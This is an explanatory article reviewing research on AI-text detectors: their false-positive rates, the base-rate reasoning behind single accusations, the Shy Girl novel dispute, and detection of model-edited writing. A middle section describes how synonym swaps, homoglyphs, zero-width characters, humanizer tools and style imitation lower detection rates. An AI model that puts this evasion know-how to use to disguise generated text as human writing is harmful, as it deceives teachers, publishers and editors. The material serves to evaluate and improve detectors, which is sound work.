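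Those 18 essays had significantly lower perplexity than the others. Someone writing in a second language tends to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which a language model can predict easily, and many early detectors treated predictable text as a sign that a machine wrote it. The two groups differed in task as well as first language, though, since one wrote timed essays for a language test and the other wrote school essays.

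According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin said its detector had a significantly higher false-positive rate for non-native writers only on texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words. The paper also mentions anecdotal evidence that both people and detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI-generated text.

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided the problem of mismatched groups by comparing versions of the same document. They used 135,389 documents, mostly academic papers and application essays, that non-native writers had sent to a professional editing service. Each document had the writer's original and a version edited by a native speaker. About 105,000 of the pairs were from 2018 to 2022, so the researchers treated every flag on those as a false positive.

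The 13 publicly available detectors in the study disagreed wildly about the unedited originals:

| Detector | Originals flagged | After professional editing |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE (trained classifier) | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| RoBERTa detector for GPT-2 | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Average log-likelihood | 99.8% | 99.9% |

Editing by a native speaker more than halved MAGE's flags on non-native English writing but increased Fast-DetectGPT's, which suggests that detectors do not simply penalise non-native English. Park and colleagues suggest that editing makes text more predictable, which raises the scores of detectors based on token probabilities, while trained classifiers respond to other features of style.

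The absolute rates are less informative than they seem because the researchers converted every detector's output to a 0-to-1 scale and applied the same threshold to all of them. A rate near 100% may only show that the threshold was unsuitable for that detector. The study also included no machine-generated text, so Binoculars' excellent result doesn't show how much of it the detector would have caught at that threshold. One of the researchers works for the editing service.

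*False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing* (Za'rour and Altakhaineh, 2026) examined papers by one second-language author whose work detectors had repeatedly flagged. The researchers built a simulated detector that looks for five signs of predictable writing, such as stock phrases and little variety in vocabulary. It flagged 38% or 62% of the papers, depending on the rule used. This helps explain how conventional academic prose can look machine-made, but it can't show how often that happens, because the researchers chose an author who had already been flagged.

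Neither study tested a commercial detector, so they don't show whether the bias persists in the tools that universities and publishers buy. A bias as large as the one in 2023 is very unlikely in the best of these tools. Pangram wrongly flagged only two of the 20,100 control pages in the web-crawl study. If non-native writers had written just one in 20 of those pages, and Pangram had wrongly flagged 5% of them, that alone would have produced about 50 false flags. A smaller gap, such as a false-flag rate of 0.01% for native writers and 0.1% for non-native writers, could easily exist without anyone having noticed. Non-native writers may now face a greater risk from using a language model to translate or polish their own work, because detectors often flag the resulting text.

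### Why a low error rate does not settle a single case

A detector's false-positive rate is measured across a collection of texts. The chance that a particular flag is wrong also depends on the base rate, as the example of 10,000 web pages showed, and on the circumstances of the case. A flag on a student's essay is more likely to be correct if the student can't explain the argument than if the teacher has seen drafts.

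Even a detector that rarely makes mistakes will wrongly flag some people if it checks enough texts. At Pangram's claimed rate of one mistake in 24,000 documents, a school system that checks a million human-written essays would wrongly flag about 42, and the scores would not distinguish those students from the ones who cheated.

A detector with a low average rate of false flags can also have a much higher rate for a few writers. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.01% of most people's texts but 5% of texts by one writer in a thousand, whose style happens to resemble a model's. The overall rate is only about 0.015%, but if the 5% risk applies independently to each text, that writer has a 64% chance of at least one false flag in 20 essays. In *Pangram is not an oracle*, prompted by an accusation against a prize-winning short story, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) discusses this difference between a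 system's measured accuracy and its output on one particular text.

Running a second detector helps less than people might expect, because detectors tend to make mistakes on the same texts. In the TOEFL study, all seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 of the 91 essays. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged at most about 3.

Detector scores can also change with the amount of text. *AI坐上文本裁判席，真的靠谱吗* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper 科技日报, reports that *Nature* found the same passage could get a different score on its own than as part of the full article.

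### Scores as proof of misconduct

In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues argue that a detector's score should never be enough to convict a student. They tested Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. On abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 15% and GPTZero 9%.

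The researchers then had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of each abstract. Pangram flagged 64% of the revised older abstracts and 80% of the revised recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. After a humanizer rewrote the machine-revised and machine-generated abstracts, the two detectors flagged fewer than 4% of them. So a student who openly uses a model to improve their own draft could be more likely to be flagged than one who has a model write everything and then disguises it.

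This is a good argument against treating a score as proof of cheating, but it isn't evidence that the detectors were wrong about the wording. Gemini was asked to rewrite the abstracts to improve the prose and sound more human, which goes well beyond correcting grammar, so much of the revised wording may have been Gemini's. Whether that breaks a rule depends on the institution.

The flags on recent abstracts are harder to interpret, because nobody knows which authors used AI. Pangram flagged 27% of recent abstracts in theology and 2% in chemistry. Karr and colleagues point out that abstracts with long words and academic vocabulary tend to score higher, and suggest that this puts writers outside the sciences at a disadvantage. But neither detector flagged any of the 152 older abstracts in theology and political science, so a field's traditional style can't be the whole explanation. Real AI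 use probably accounts for many of the recent flags. The correlation with vocabulary also comes from original and machine-revised abstracts combined, so it may partly reflect Gemini's tendency to use such words.

The companies that sell detectors largely agree that a score isn't proof. Turnitin's vice-president of AI, Josh Johnston, told Times Higher Education that a result should start a conversation between teacher and student. Turnitin doesn't report scores below 20% and aims to keep false positives under 1%, accepting that it will miss some machine text. Pangram recommends also looking at drafts, notes and revision history. In one case described by 科技日报, the American Association for Cancer Research questioned a peer reviewer about a suspicious score, and the reviewer admitted using AI.

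This advice only protects writers if the people who use detectors follow it, and an employer or client can choose someone else without investigating. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes how Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, sent a writing sample to a prospective client, who replied that several detectors had flagged it. McGraw says she wrote it all herself and told the client so, but decided that the job was too minor to pursue.

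An inquiry may not settle the matter either. Several companies now sell software that records a writer's keystrokes and revisions as evidence of human authorship. But according to 凤凰网科技's *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026), a Chinese summary of a WIRED report, Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, points out that someone can type machine-generated text by hand or use a program that imitates typing. Honest writers may also have gaps in their records because they move between documents or dictate notes on a phone.

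### The dispute over *Shy Girl*

In March 2026 the publisher Hachette cancelled the American edition of *Shy Girl*, a horror novel that Mia Ballard had first self-published, and withdrew the British edition. According to Publishers Weekly (2026), readers had been raising concerns about its prose for months, and Hachette acted shortly after the *New York Times* approached it with evidence of AI use. The *Times* said this appeared to be the first commercial novel a major publisher had pulled over such evidence, according to The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books*.

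Pangram classified about 78% of the text as AI-generated, but the suspicion didn't begin with a detector. Jane Friedman, who writes about the publishing industry, stresses that the first evidence came from readers who had analysed the novel, and that the *Times* drew on material from the publishing consultant Thad McIlroy.

Ballard denies using AI to write the book. She told the *Times* that an acquaintance she had hired to edit the original version had used it. "My name is ruined for something I didn't even personally do," she said, in a statement quoted by BANG Premier's *Horror novel cancelled amid AI concerns*. She says she is pursuing legal action.

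Pangram's score is consistent with both Ballard's account and the accusation. The 78% is the share of the text that Pangram classified as AI-generated, not the probability that Ballard used AI. If an editor had a model rewrite most of a human manuscript, the published book could get the same score as one a model had written from the start. The manuscript Ballard gave the editor would be much better evidence, especially with a file history showing when she wrote it. A low score for that manuscript would strongly support her account, and a score near 78% would count heavily against it.

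## What paraphrasing, disguise and style imitation do to detection

The very low error rates of the best detectors apply to text that nobody has tried to disguise. Someone who wants to avoid detection can replace words, replace individual characters, or have a model write in a different style. Each of these changes disrupts a different signal, so a detector can withstand one and fail on another.

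### Replacing words

Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and similar detectors look for text that favours likely words more than human writing does. A synonym is usually less likely than the word a model picked, so every replacement weakens the evidence. In the earlier Fast-DetectGPT example, a 100-token text with 80 first-choice tokens scored 3.4. If 20 of those give way to 15 second choices and 5 third choices, the score drops to zero, which is typical of human text. (This ignores the effect of each replacement on the predictions for later words.)

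Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested nine openly available detectors, setting each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of unaltered human texts. After software replaced about a fifth of the words with synonyms, the share of machine texts detected fell from 74% to 30% for Binoculars and from 69% to 22% for Fast-DetectGPT. The AUROC of two trained classifiers fell by less than 0.03, probably because they respond to style as well as to the probability of each word. But these classifiers were already weak. One of them, RADAR, detected 24% of machine texts before the change and 16% after, so Binoculars was still the better detector.

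DIPPER, a paraphrasing model that rewrites whole sentences, defeated DetectGPT in 2023 but had much less effect on newer detectors in this test. The share of machine texts that Binoculars detected fell only from 74% to 68%, while its AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.94.

An AUROC can rise while detection falls because it also depends on the scores of the machine texts that the detector misses. Before paraphrasing, the 74% of machine texts that Binoculars caught scored above almost every human text, so an AUROC of 0.85 implies that the other 26% scored above fewer than half of the human texts. After paraphrasing, the missed texts scored above roughly 80% of the human texts. DIPPER is itself a language model whose output has its own patterns, and Shill and Nandi found that its rewriting made the scores more uniform. The lowest-scoring machine texts scored higher after rewriting, but most stayed below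 the threshold, so the higher AUROC would not help someone using the detector.

### Replacing characters

Before a language model processes a text, software converts it into tokens using the numeric code of each character. Some Cyrillic and Greek letters, called homoglyphs, look exactly like Latin ones but have different codes, so swapping them in turns a common word into a string of rare tokens. Zero-width characters, which are invisible, also break up familiar words.

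The effect of zero-width characters and homoglyphs varies widely between detectors. A RoBERTa classifier caught none of the machine texts that contained either. Average log-likelihood caught 95% of machine texts with zero-width characters, compared with 21% of unaltered ones, probably because a recurring invisible character is easy to predict and makes the whole text look very predictable. Homoglyphs can also help or hurt the same method, depending on the scoring model. They raised Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.72 to 0.96 with GPT-2 and lowered it from 0.83 to 0.52 with GPT-Neo.

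Developers can undo most of these changes before they score a text. In Shill and Nandi's tests, removing zero-width characters restored 97% of the documents exactly, and all nine detectors then worked as well as before. Reversing homoglyphs requires a table that maps each one to the letter it resembles. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, found that homoglyphs let 41% of machine texts escape a RoBERTa detector, and that using such a table cut the share to 2%. A standard form of Unicode normalisation made no difference, because it doesn't convert letters between alphabets.

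Using a larger table of confusable characters to clean text can increase false positives. When Shill and Nandi used Unicode's full list, it altered 15% of the clean documents, and four of the nine detectors wrongly flagged more human texts. Their own table of 47 characters altered 3% and caused no extra false positives. Neither kind of cleaning can reverse synonym substitutions, since synonyms are ordinary words.

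Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaLens*, tested Pangram 4 on a benchmark that includes machine texts altered with homoglyphs or zero-width characters, and Pangram caught every altered text. EditLens, an open detector, caught 98% of the unaltered machine texts, 4% of those with homoglyphs and none of those with zero-width characters. Pangram most likely cleans its input first. If so, these tests mainly show whether a developer has added that simple step, and show little about how well the detector recognises machine writing.

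### Altering the human texts as well

Most tests of robustness alter the machine texts but compare them with untouched human writing. Shill and Nandi call this a one-sided test. In their two-sided test, the human texts go through the same change. With S for the detector's score, the two versions of AUROC are

one-sided = P(S(altered machine text) > S(original human text))  
two-sided = P(S(altered machine text) > S(altered human text))

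The comparison of the two measures covered 162 combinations of detector and alteration. In the one-sided test, 39 alterations appeared to improve detection, and 31 of those improvements were statistically significant. In the two-sided test, no improvements were significant, but 93 losses were.

Zero-width characters raised the AUROC of log-likelihood from 0.75 to nearly 1 in the one-sided test, but lowered it to 0.58 in the two-sided test. The detector had been reacting to the invisible characters themselves. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary human texts, it flagged 98% of human texts containing them.

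Paraphrasing had a milder version of this effect. Binoculars' two-sided AUROC fell from 0.85 on unaltered text to 0.81. Binoculars flagged 14% of the paraphrased human texts as machine-generated and Fast-DetectGPT flagged 20%, but log-likelihood flagged almost none. It is debatable whether these flags are errors, because much of the wording came from DIPPER. Flagging human text that contains invisible characters is clearly an error, since every word is still the author's.

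A higher AUROC after an alteration is therefore evidence of robustness only if the human texts were altered in the same way. Results that show a drop in detection, such as DIPPER's effect on DetectGPT, remain valid, because a cheat can disguise a machine text while other writers leave theirs unaltered. But a one-sided test, which alters only the machine texts, doesn't measure how often a detector flags honest writers whose text has passed through other software. On DetectRL, one of the two public benchmarks in the study, translating only the machine texts into another language and back raised RADAR's AUROC from 0.92 to 0.96, but RADAR also flagged 37% of the human texts that had gone through the same translation.

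The 98% figure is a worst case because the test added zero-width characters so densely that almost no original three-character sequence survived. Text copied from a web page would normally contain only a few of these characters. Manual edits can also change scores. In the study of professional editing described earlier, Park and colleagues found shifts large enough to matter in practice for 7 of 13 detectors.

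### Rewriting by chatbots and humanizers

Creanga and Dinu asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, to rewrite machine-generated texts three times to make them sound more human. Their RoBERTa detector caught all of the originals and 95% of the rewrites. They argue that rewriting strengthened the traces of machine authorship. The ratio of distinct verbs to all verbs in a text rose from 0.77 to 0.92, further from the 0.57 in human texts.

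This explanation is doubtful because the rewrites contained only 18 verbs on average, compared with 50 in the originals and 62 in the human texts. A short text has fewer chances to repeat a verb, so the measure would rise even if the style stayed the same. A simpler explanation is that Mistral is a language model, so its rewrites are machine-generated whatever the prompt asks for.

The 95% is also less impressive than it sounds, since the detector flagged 76% of human scientific abstracts at the same threshold. At a much stricter threshold, it flagged no human abstracts but caught only 1.2% of the machine texts. Its AUROC on scientific abstracts was 1.000, so some threshold must have separated human from machine abstracts almost perfectly, but the two that Creanga and Dinu reported were far from it.

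Commercial humanizers, which are designed to get past detectors, can be far more effective. Undetectable AI, the humanizer in the study by Karr and colleagues described earlier, got nearly all the machine-written abstracts past Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero. On the recent abstracts, Pangram's average score after humanizing was only 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tool made the texts about a quarter longer and more repetitive, with fewer long words and less academic vocabulary. It also reduced the correlation between the two detectors' scores from 0.74 to 0.19.

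Newer results for Pangram are much better. Rajendhran and colleagues compared Pangram 4's detection rates before and after texts were disguised in various ways. StealthGPT, the humanizer also used in the BFI study, lowered the rate from 99.8% to 94.2%, and the humanizing in another benchmark lowered it from 98% to 79%. In the same two tests, EditLens's rate fell from 95% to 5% and from 90% to zero.

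Humanizers can change the content of a text as well as its wording. Rajendhran and colleagues outlined machine texts before and after StealthGPT rewrote them, and found only 43% of the original points in the new outlines. Outlining is imprecise, and even when the only change was adding zero-width characters, which doesn't affect content, just 84% of the points reappeared. The gap between the two figures still suggests that a humanized essay may no longer make the argument its user wanted to submit. Karr and colleagues didn't check whether humanized abstracts were still scientifically accurate, so their figures measure how often the abstracts escaped detection, not how often they were usable.

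### Writing in a different style from the start

Paraphrasers and humanizers work on a finished text. Giving a model samples of an author's writing instead changes the probabilities of all the words it then writes, so sentence length, punctuation and the way the text develops its subject can all change together. The detector has no access to the samples, so it can't allow for them, just as it couldn't allow for the request in the capybara example. Most collections for testing detectors contain only texts that models wrote without human examples, according to *DACTYL* (2025), a dataset built to fill this gap.

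In June 2026, Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors on machine-generated text that imitated human authors' styles. It collected 495 human passages of about 500 words, five from each of 99 authors. The passages were split equally among blogs, fiction and scientific papers, all published before 2022. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each read an author's five passages and wrote a new piece in the same style, on a subject of the model's choice. Each model then wrote on the same subject from a basic prompt such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". This gave 297 imitations and 297 plainly prompted passages.

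| Passages | Pangram 3.3.2 | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Plainly prompted, missed | 0% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Imitations, missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Imitated blogs, missed | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Imitated fiction, missed | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Imitated science, missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |

Most of the human-written passages that Originality.ai wrongly flagged were fiction (16 of 165 fiction passages). The other two detectors flagged none of the 495 human-written passages, but with a sample of that size, their actual false-positive rates could still be around half a percent.

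Epoch AI doesn't explain why imitated science was the hardest to detect. The subject matter can't be the reason, because the detectors caught all but one of the scientific passages written from a plain prompt. A short prompt may produce a general explanation of a topic, whereas five extracts from real papers lead the model to follow the conventions of scientific writing, which leave less room for its usual style.

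Pangram also missed more of Gemini's imitations (20%) than of Claude's or GPT-5.5's (5% each). It missed 16 of Gemini's 33 imitations of scientific writing, though with so few passages the true rate could plausibly be anything from about a third to two-thirds. Epoch AI counted a "mixed" verdict as a miss because a model had written the whole passage. If "mixed" counted as a detection, Pangram's overall miss rate on imitations would be 6% and GPTZero's 9%.

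A much simpler instruction can also reduce detection. The University of Florida's announcement *Watching the detectors* (2026) describes a study that Patrick Traynor and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They took about 6,000 papers submitted to leading computer security conferences before ChatGPT, had language models write a counterpart to each, and ran both sets through five popular commercial detectors. False-positive rates ranged from 0.05% to 68.6%, and false-negative rates from 0.3% to 99.6%. The announcement doesn't match these rates to products, so readers can't tell from it which detectors to avoid.

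Two of the five performed well until the researchers asked the models to use more complex vocabulary. The university says reliability then dropped dramatically, but gives no figure. Other studies suggest the opposite. Creanga and Dinu's detector caught every text that Mistral had written in the style of someone with a PhD, and Karr and colleagues found that academic vocabulary went with higher scores from Pangram and GPTZero. These results can all be correct, because rare words make a text less predictable and so more human by the measure of a detector that relies on perplexity, while a trained classifier may have learned to associate elaborate words with machine-generated text.

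Traynor's conclusion that nobody has the tools to measure how much academic writing is AI-generated probably goes too far. If a detector wrongly flags 0.05% of human papers and flags 10% of all recent papers, nearly all of those recent flags must be correct, provided that its false-positive rate is the same for recent human writing. In that case, 10% is a reasonable minimum for the AI-generated share. Disguise makes it hard to know how much higher the true share is.

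### What robustness benchmarks measure

Researchers usually test detectors on public benchmarks, which are collections of human and machine texts that often include altered versions. The best known is RAID, from 2024. It has about 15,000 human texts and 509,000 generated ones, from eleven models and eight kinds of writing. With altered versions included, the number of generated texts rises to around six million. DetectRL, from the same year, has 11,200 human texts and 11,200 generated ones in four kinds of writing.

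Results on these benchmarks depend heavily on which models wrote the texts. On RAID, Binoculars had a perfect AUROC on text from ChatGPT but only 0.43, worse than guessing, on text randomly sampled from MPT, an older open model. That gap is about three times as large as the drop caused by the most harmful alteration in Shill and Nandi's tests. A detector's average can therefore change with the benchmark's mix of models, and the models in RAID and DetectRL are now at least two years old.

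Benchmarks can also contain errors. Shill and Nandi found that in one ready-made DetectRL test set, 336 of the 1,008 texts labelled as human-written were machine-generated. A perfect detector would appear to have a 33% false-positive rate on that set.

Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee (2025), in *Beyond Easy Wins*, introduced a benchmark called SHIELD, with 87,500 human texts and 612,500 machine versions of them. It has graded levels of difficulty, in which software replaces more and more of the words that are typical of machine text. It also replaces AUROC with a measure that gives most weight to low false-positive rates. If t is the false-positive rate, the weight is proportional to

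2^(−20t)

so it halves with every five percentage points. Of the two imaginary detectors with an AUROC of 0.9 in the opening section, the one that works without false positives scores 0.90 on SHIELD's measure, and the other scores 0.25.

SHIELD then multiplies a detector's average score by a stability factor,

2^(−10σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of its false-positive rate across different tests. A detector with an average of 0.90 and a σ of 0.1 ends up with 0.45. The weakness of this factor is that SHIELD picks a new best threshold for each test before it records the false-positive rate. Someone who uses a detector has to choose one threshold in advance. If the best threshold moves a long way but the false-positive rate at that threshold stays the same, SHIELD rates the detector as perfectly stable, even though any fixed threshold would fail on some texts.

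### How developers respond

Besides cleaning up characters, developers can train a detector on disguised text. RADAR was an early attempt, and in Shill and Nandi's tests, paraphrasing reduced its detection rate only from 24% to 21%. That robustness is of little use, because RADAR missed about three-quarters of machine text even when it was unaltered.

Rajendhran and colleagues provide better evidence. They trained a classifier, ProseLens, on about 840,000 ordinary web pages that Pangram had labelled. ProseLens was as good as Pangram 4 on unaltered machine text, but it caught 64% of text that StealthGPT had rewritten, while Pangram caught 94%. Pangram's training data may have included humanized examples that were missing from ProseLens's, though the two systems could differ in other ways.

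Shill and Nandi tested another possible defence, paraphrasing a text before scoring it, and it made detection worse. On 100 human and 100 machine texts, with five paraphrases of each, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.81. The method seemed like it might help because someone who disguises a text can't control what a second paraphraser will do to it. But the paraphrases mostly reflected the paraphraser's style, which hid the difference between human and machine text that the detector was supposed to find.

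Developers also need to test at a fixed false-positive rate and then check whether that rate holds for other kinds of human text. When Shill and Nandi shortened documents to 50 words, RADAR's detection rate rose from 24% to 74%, but at the same threshold it also flagged 61% of 50-word human texts. The detection rate alone would have made RADAR look more accurate on short texts than it was.

### Why studies of the same detector disagree

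Published miss rates for Pangram on disguised text range from a few percent to almost everything.

| Study | Pangram version | Disguise | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFI | 2025 | StealthGPT | at most 5% |
| Karr and colleagues | 3.2 | Undetectable AI | 97–98% |
| Epoch AI | 3.3.2 | Imitation of an author | 10% |
| Rajendhran and colleagues | 4 | StealthGPT | 6% |
| Rajendhran and colleagues | 4 | Humanizer in another benchmark | 21% |

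The rewriting tool probably accounts for much of the difference. Pangram did well in both studies that tested it against StealthGPT, a year apart, and its very high miss rate was against a different tool. The version may also matter, because the company retrains its detector and humanizer companies update their tools in turn. Running Pangram 3.2 and 4 on the same humanized abstracts would show how much of the improvement is due to retraining.

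The texts differed too. Two-thirds of the machine texts in the study by Karr and colleagues were revisions of human abstracts, which are harder to classify than text that a model wrote from scratch. Even before the texts were humanized, Pangram missed between 18% and 36% of the revisions but under 3% of the abstracts written from scratch. The abstracts were also shorter than Epoch AI's passages, at around 180 words compared with about 500.

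Small choices by researchers can have large effects on detection results. In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Kirichenko (2026) gave the same models the same 45 writing tasks in Russian and changed only how the instructions described each task. The scores from three detection methods moved in one direction, and those from a fourth, a language model acting as judge, moved in the other. In one test, Kirichenko removed only the marks that set words in bold. This changed where the software separated headings from ordinary prose, and a confident verdict of "machine" became "human".

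## Text written by people and edited by models

In about two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT, people ask it to change text they supply, according to an OpenAI study that Pangram cites. The resulting text can be hard to label as human or machine-generated, even when the writers disclose how they produced it. Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) explain in *SnapJudge*, a paper on detecting machine-written mathematics, that they drafted most of the main text themselves, had Claude polish it, and then revised it again. They wrote some passages in Chinese for Claude to translate, and Claude produced most of the first draft of the appendix.

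Mixed authorship takes at least four forms. A model may correct only the spelling and grammar of a person's draft, or it may rewrite the draft so heavily that most of the wording is new. A person may revise a draft that a model wrote, or write every word of a text whose argument or plot came from a model. A detector that gives a yes-or-no answer based on wording can flag a student's essay because a model rewrote it, even if all the ideas are the student's own. It can also classify a story as human-written when the plot came from a chatbot.

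### How detectors treat light polishing

In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) tested 12 detectors on human writing that language models had polished. They took 300 texts, including blog posts, emails, news stories and speeches, and had five models polish each one to 11 degrees, from "extremely minor" changes to major ones, which gave about 14,700 usable versions. When GPT-4o did the minimal polishing, each detector flagged between 10% and 75% of the texts. GLTR flagged about 7% of the untouched originals but 41% of the versions with extremely minor polishing.

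Many detectors also flagged lightly and heavily edited texts at similar rates. A large RoBERTa detector flagged 48% of texts with minor polishing and 52% of those with major polishing. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 10% of texts when the model was told to change 1% of the words, and slightly fewer when it was told to change 75%.

Some polishing labeled "minimal" was more extensive, because the labels describe what the researchers requested and models often did something else. GPT-4o changed about 15% of the text on average when asked for extremely minor edits and 35% when asked for minor edits. A request to change 75% of the words led to changes in only 38%.

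The thresholds also make the commercial detectors look stricter than they are in normal use. Saha and Feizi chose the threshold that best separated 300 human texts from 300 machine texts, which for Pangram was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. At that setting, Pangram flagged 43% of the texts that Llama-2-7B had polished extremely lightly. It flagged none of the 300 originals, so the editing had clearly raised the scores, but a score just above zero does not mean that a machine wrote the text.

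### Predicting the degree of editing

In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) treat editing as a matter of degree. Their model gives a text a score from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully machine-generated). To get training texts with a known amount of editing, they had language models edit human texts and measured how much each edited version differed from its original.

As Huang and colleagues describe the procedure, software turns both versions into vectors, like those used to search stored model output. The distance d is 1 minus their similarity. The training target is then

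degree of editing = (d − 0.03) / 0.12

with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1. A distance of 0.06 gives a degree of 0.25, and a distance of 0.15 or more counts as fully machine-generated. EditLens needs the original only in training. Afterwards it predicts the degree from the edited text alone.

This target probably weights changes in content more than changes in wording, because the vectors mainly represent meaning. Scores on about 1,800 texts edited with Grammarly, a writing assistant, fit that pattern. Texts edited with the instruction "Fix any mistakes" scored close to human text, while those edited with "Make it more detailed" scored higher.

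Pangram released two EditLens models for non-commercial use under the name Open Pangram, both small enough to run on a laptop. They are separate from the company's commercial detector, which uses the same technology for its "lightly" and "moderately" AI-assisted labels. In the company's tests on a roughly equal mix of human, edited and machine-generated texts, the larger open model picked the right category 89.5% of the time, compared with 92% for the commercial Pangram 3.2 and 57% for Binoculars. The company says people should not use the open models to enforce rules on AI at school or work.

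In an outside comparison, *SnapJudge* found that EditLens flagged 59.3% of the edited texts in EditLens's own test set at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while Binoculars flagged 0.9%. The test favours EditLens, because its training data came from the same collection. Binoculars also caught only 19% of the fully machine-generated texts in this collection at the same false-positive rate, so its 0.9% is little evidence of a particular weakness on edited text. The 41% that EditLens did not flag are not necessarily errors, since a lightly corrected text should get a low score.

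Huang and colleagues also ran both detectors on Saha and Feizi's polished texts, again at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Polishing requested | Flagged by EditLens | Flagged by Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely minor | 8% | 5% |
| Minor | 13% | 6% |
| Slightly major | 46% | 9% |
| Major | 65% | 18% |

With a strict threshold, detectors flag few lightly polished texts, and the share that EditLens flags rises steeply with the amount of polishing. Its advantage doesn't carry over to mathematics, where it flagged only 1.5% of human-written proofs that a model had completely reworded.

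### Marking the edited words

A single score can't show whether a model lightly touched a whole essay or rewrote one paragraph. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MixDetect*, published in September, make a prediction for every word instead. (This is a different Bao from the one behind Fast-DetectGPT.)

Training starts by lining up each edited text with its original. Exact matches serve as anchors, and between them the software pairs words with similar meanings, keeping them in order. Each word in the edited text then gets a label:

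- A word that was already in the original counts as unedited.
- A replacement counts as edited, with an intensity of 1 minus its similarity to the word it replaced. If the similarity is 0.8, the intensity is 0.2.
- An inserted word counts as edited with an intensity of 1.

The trained detector sees only the finished text. For each word, it estimates the probability of an edit and how large that edit would be. Averaging over the text gives a scope Q, the share of words edited, and an intensity M, the average size of the edits. The overall amount of editing is

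S = Q × M

S is 0.12 whether a model changed 60% of the words with an intensity of 0.2 or 15% of the words with an intensity of 0.8, although in the second case the text contains a passage that is largely the model's.

MixDetect separated edited from unedited words with an AUROC of 0.885. This figure pools words from many documents, so it may partly reflect an ability to tell heavily edited texts from lightly edited ones. Its estimates of edit intensity were much less reliable, correlating at only 0.38 with the measured size of individual replacements. It cannot detect deletions, because a deleted word leaves nothing to label.

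On Saha and Feizi's texts, requests for heavier polishing mostly raised the scope and left the intensity fairly stable. Bao, Ren and colleagues also tested revisions made by people. The overall score fell when people edited machine drafts and hardly moved when they edited human drafts, so it doesn't simply respond to any revision.

### Editing leaves different traces from generation

Shan, Lee and Hao (August 2026) found in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* that edited text does not look like a diluted version of machine-generated text. They measured 14 simple features of style in about 45,000 human and machine-generated texts and 273,420 edited ones.

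Generated text had a consistent profile across eight models and five kinds of writing. Within each document, its vocabulary was more varied than that of human text, and its word use was more evenly spread, as measured by entropy. A simple classifier using only 14 features separated generated from human text with 92% accuracy, though this fell to 79% for GPT-OSS 120B, one of OpenAI's open models.

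To measure the effect of editing, Shan and colleagues divided the average change in each feature by the standard deviation of that change. Variety of vocabulary rose only slightly (0.24), and entropy fell (−0.28), the opposite of what generation does. The share of content words, such as nouns and verbs, showed by far the largest effect (−3.10), which means that it dropped very consistently, though not necessarily by much. The pattern also depended on which model did the editing. GPT-OSS 120B raised entropy, while the other two models lowered it.

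"Do not" in the title therefore means that edited text lacks the footprint of generation, not that edited text cannot be detected. The table gives the AUROC for each pair of categories.

| Method | Human or generated | Edited or generated | Human or edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 features of style | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| EditLens, larger model | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

EditLens was better at detecting that a model had edited a text, while stylistic features were better at distinguishing editing from generation. A detector trained only on purely human and purely generated text may therefore miss edited text, or flag it for reasons largely unrelated to how much the model contributed.

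### Polished or generated?

Many institutions allow people to polish text with a model but not to generate it, so they need a detector that can distinguish polished text from generated text. SnapJudge shows how difficult this is for a detector with a single score. It takes images of pages as input because extracting text from a PDF garbles formulas. Huang and colleagues trained it on passages from mathematical papers and on versions that a model wrote after reading the rest of each paper. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 92% of proofs by leading models, while Pangram 4, using extracted text and a threshold adjusted to the same rate, detected 66%.

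SnapJudge was also tested on peer reviews of scientific papers, some written by models and some written by people and then polished by a model. At its initial threshold, it caught at least 96% of the machine-written reviews but also flagged many of the polished ones. With the threshold raised so that it flagged at most 1% of the polished reviews, it caught only 57% of the machine-written reviews in the easier set and 12% in the harder one.

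Adding "polished" as a third category in training largely solved the problem on test data. The new version classified at least 96% of the machine-written reviews correctly and called at most 0.4% of the polished ones machine-generated. But similar three-way detectors gave odd results on recent research papers, classifying up to 31% of passages in a month as generated but never more than 1.1% as polished. Huang and colleagues suggest that researchers now use models for much more than polishing. Another explanation may be that real polishing, perhaps over several rounds with newer models, doesn't resemble the training examples, which came from a single request to improve fluency and clarity. Huang and colleagues haven't settled the question, and their public demo counts polished text as human.

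### Looking for machine ideas

In August 2026 the investor Stanley Druckenmiller published an opinion piece in the *Wall Street Journal* that Pangram classified as entirely AI-generated. "Of course I used AI," he said. The editor responsible, Paul Gigot, replied that what matters is whether such a piece reflects the author's original argument, which no detector of machine wording can check.

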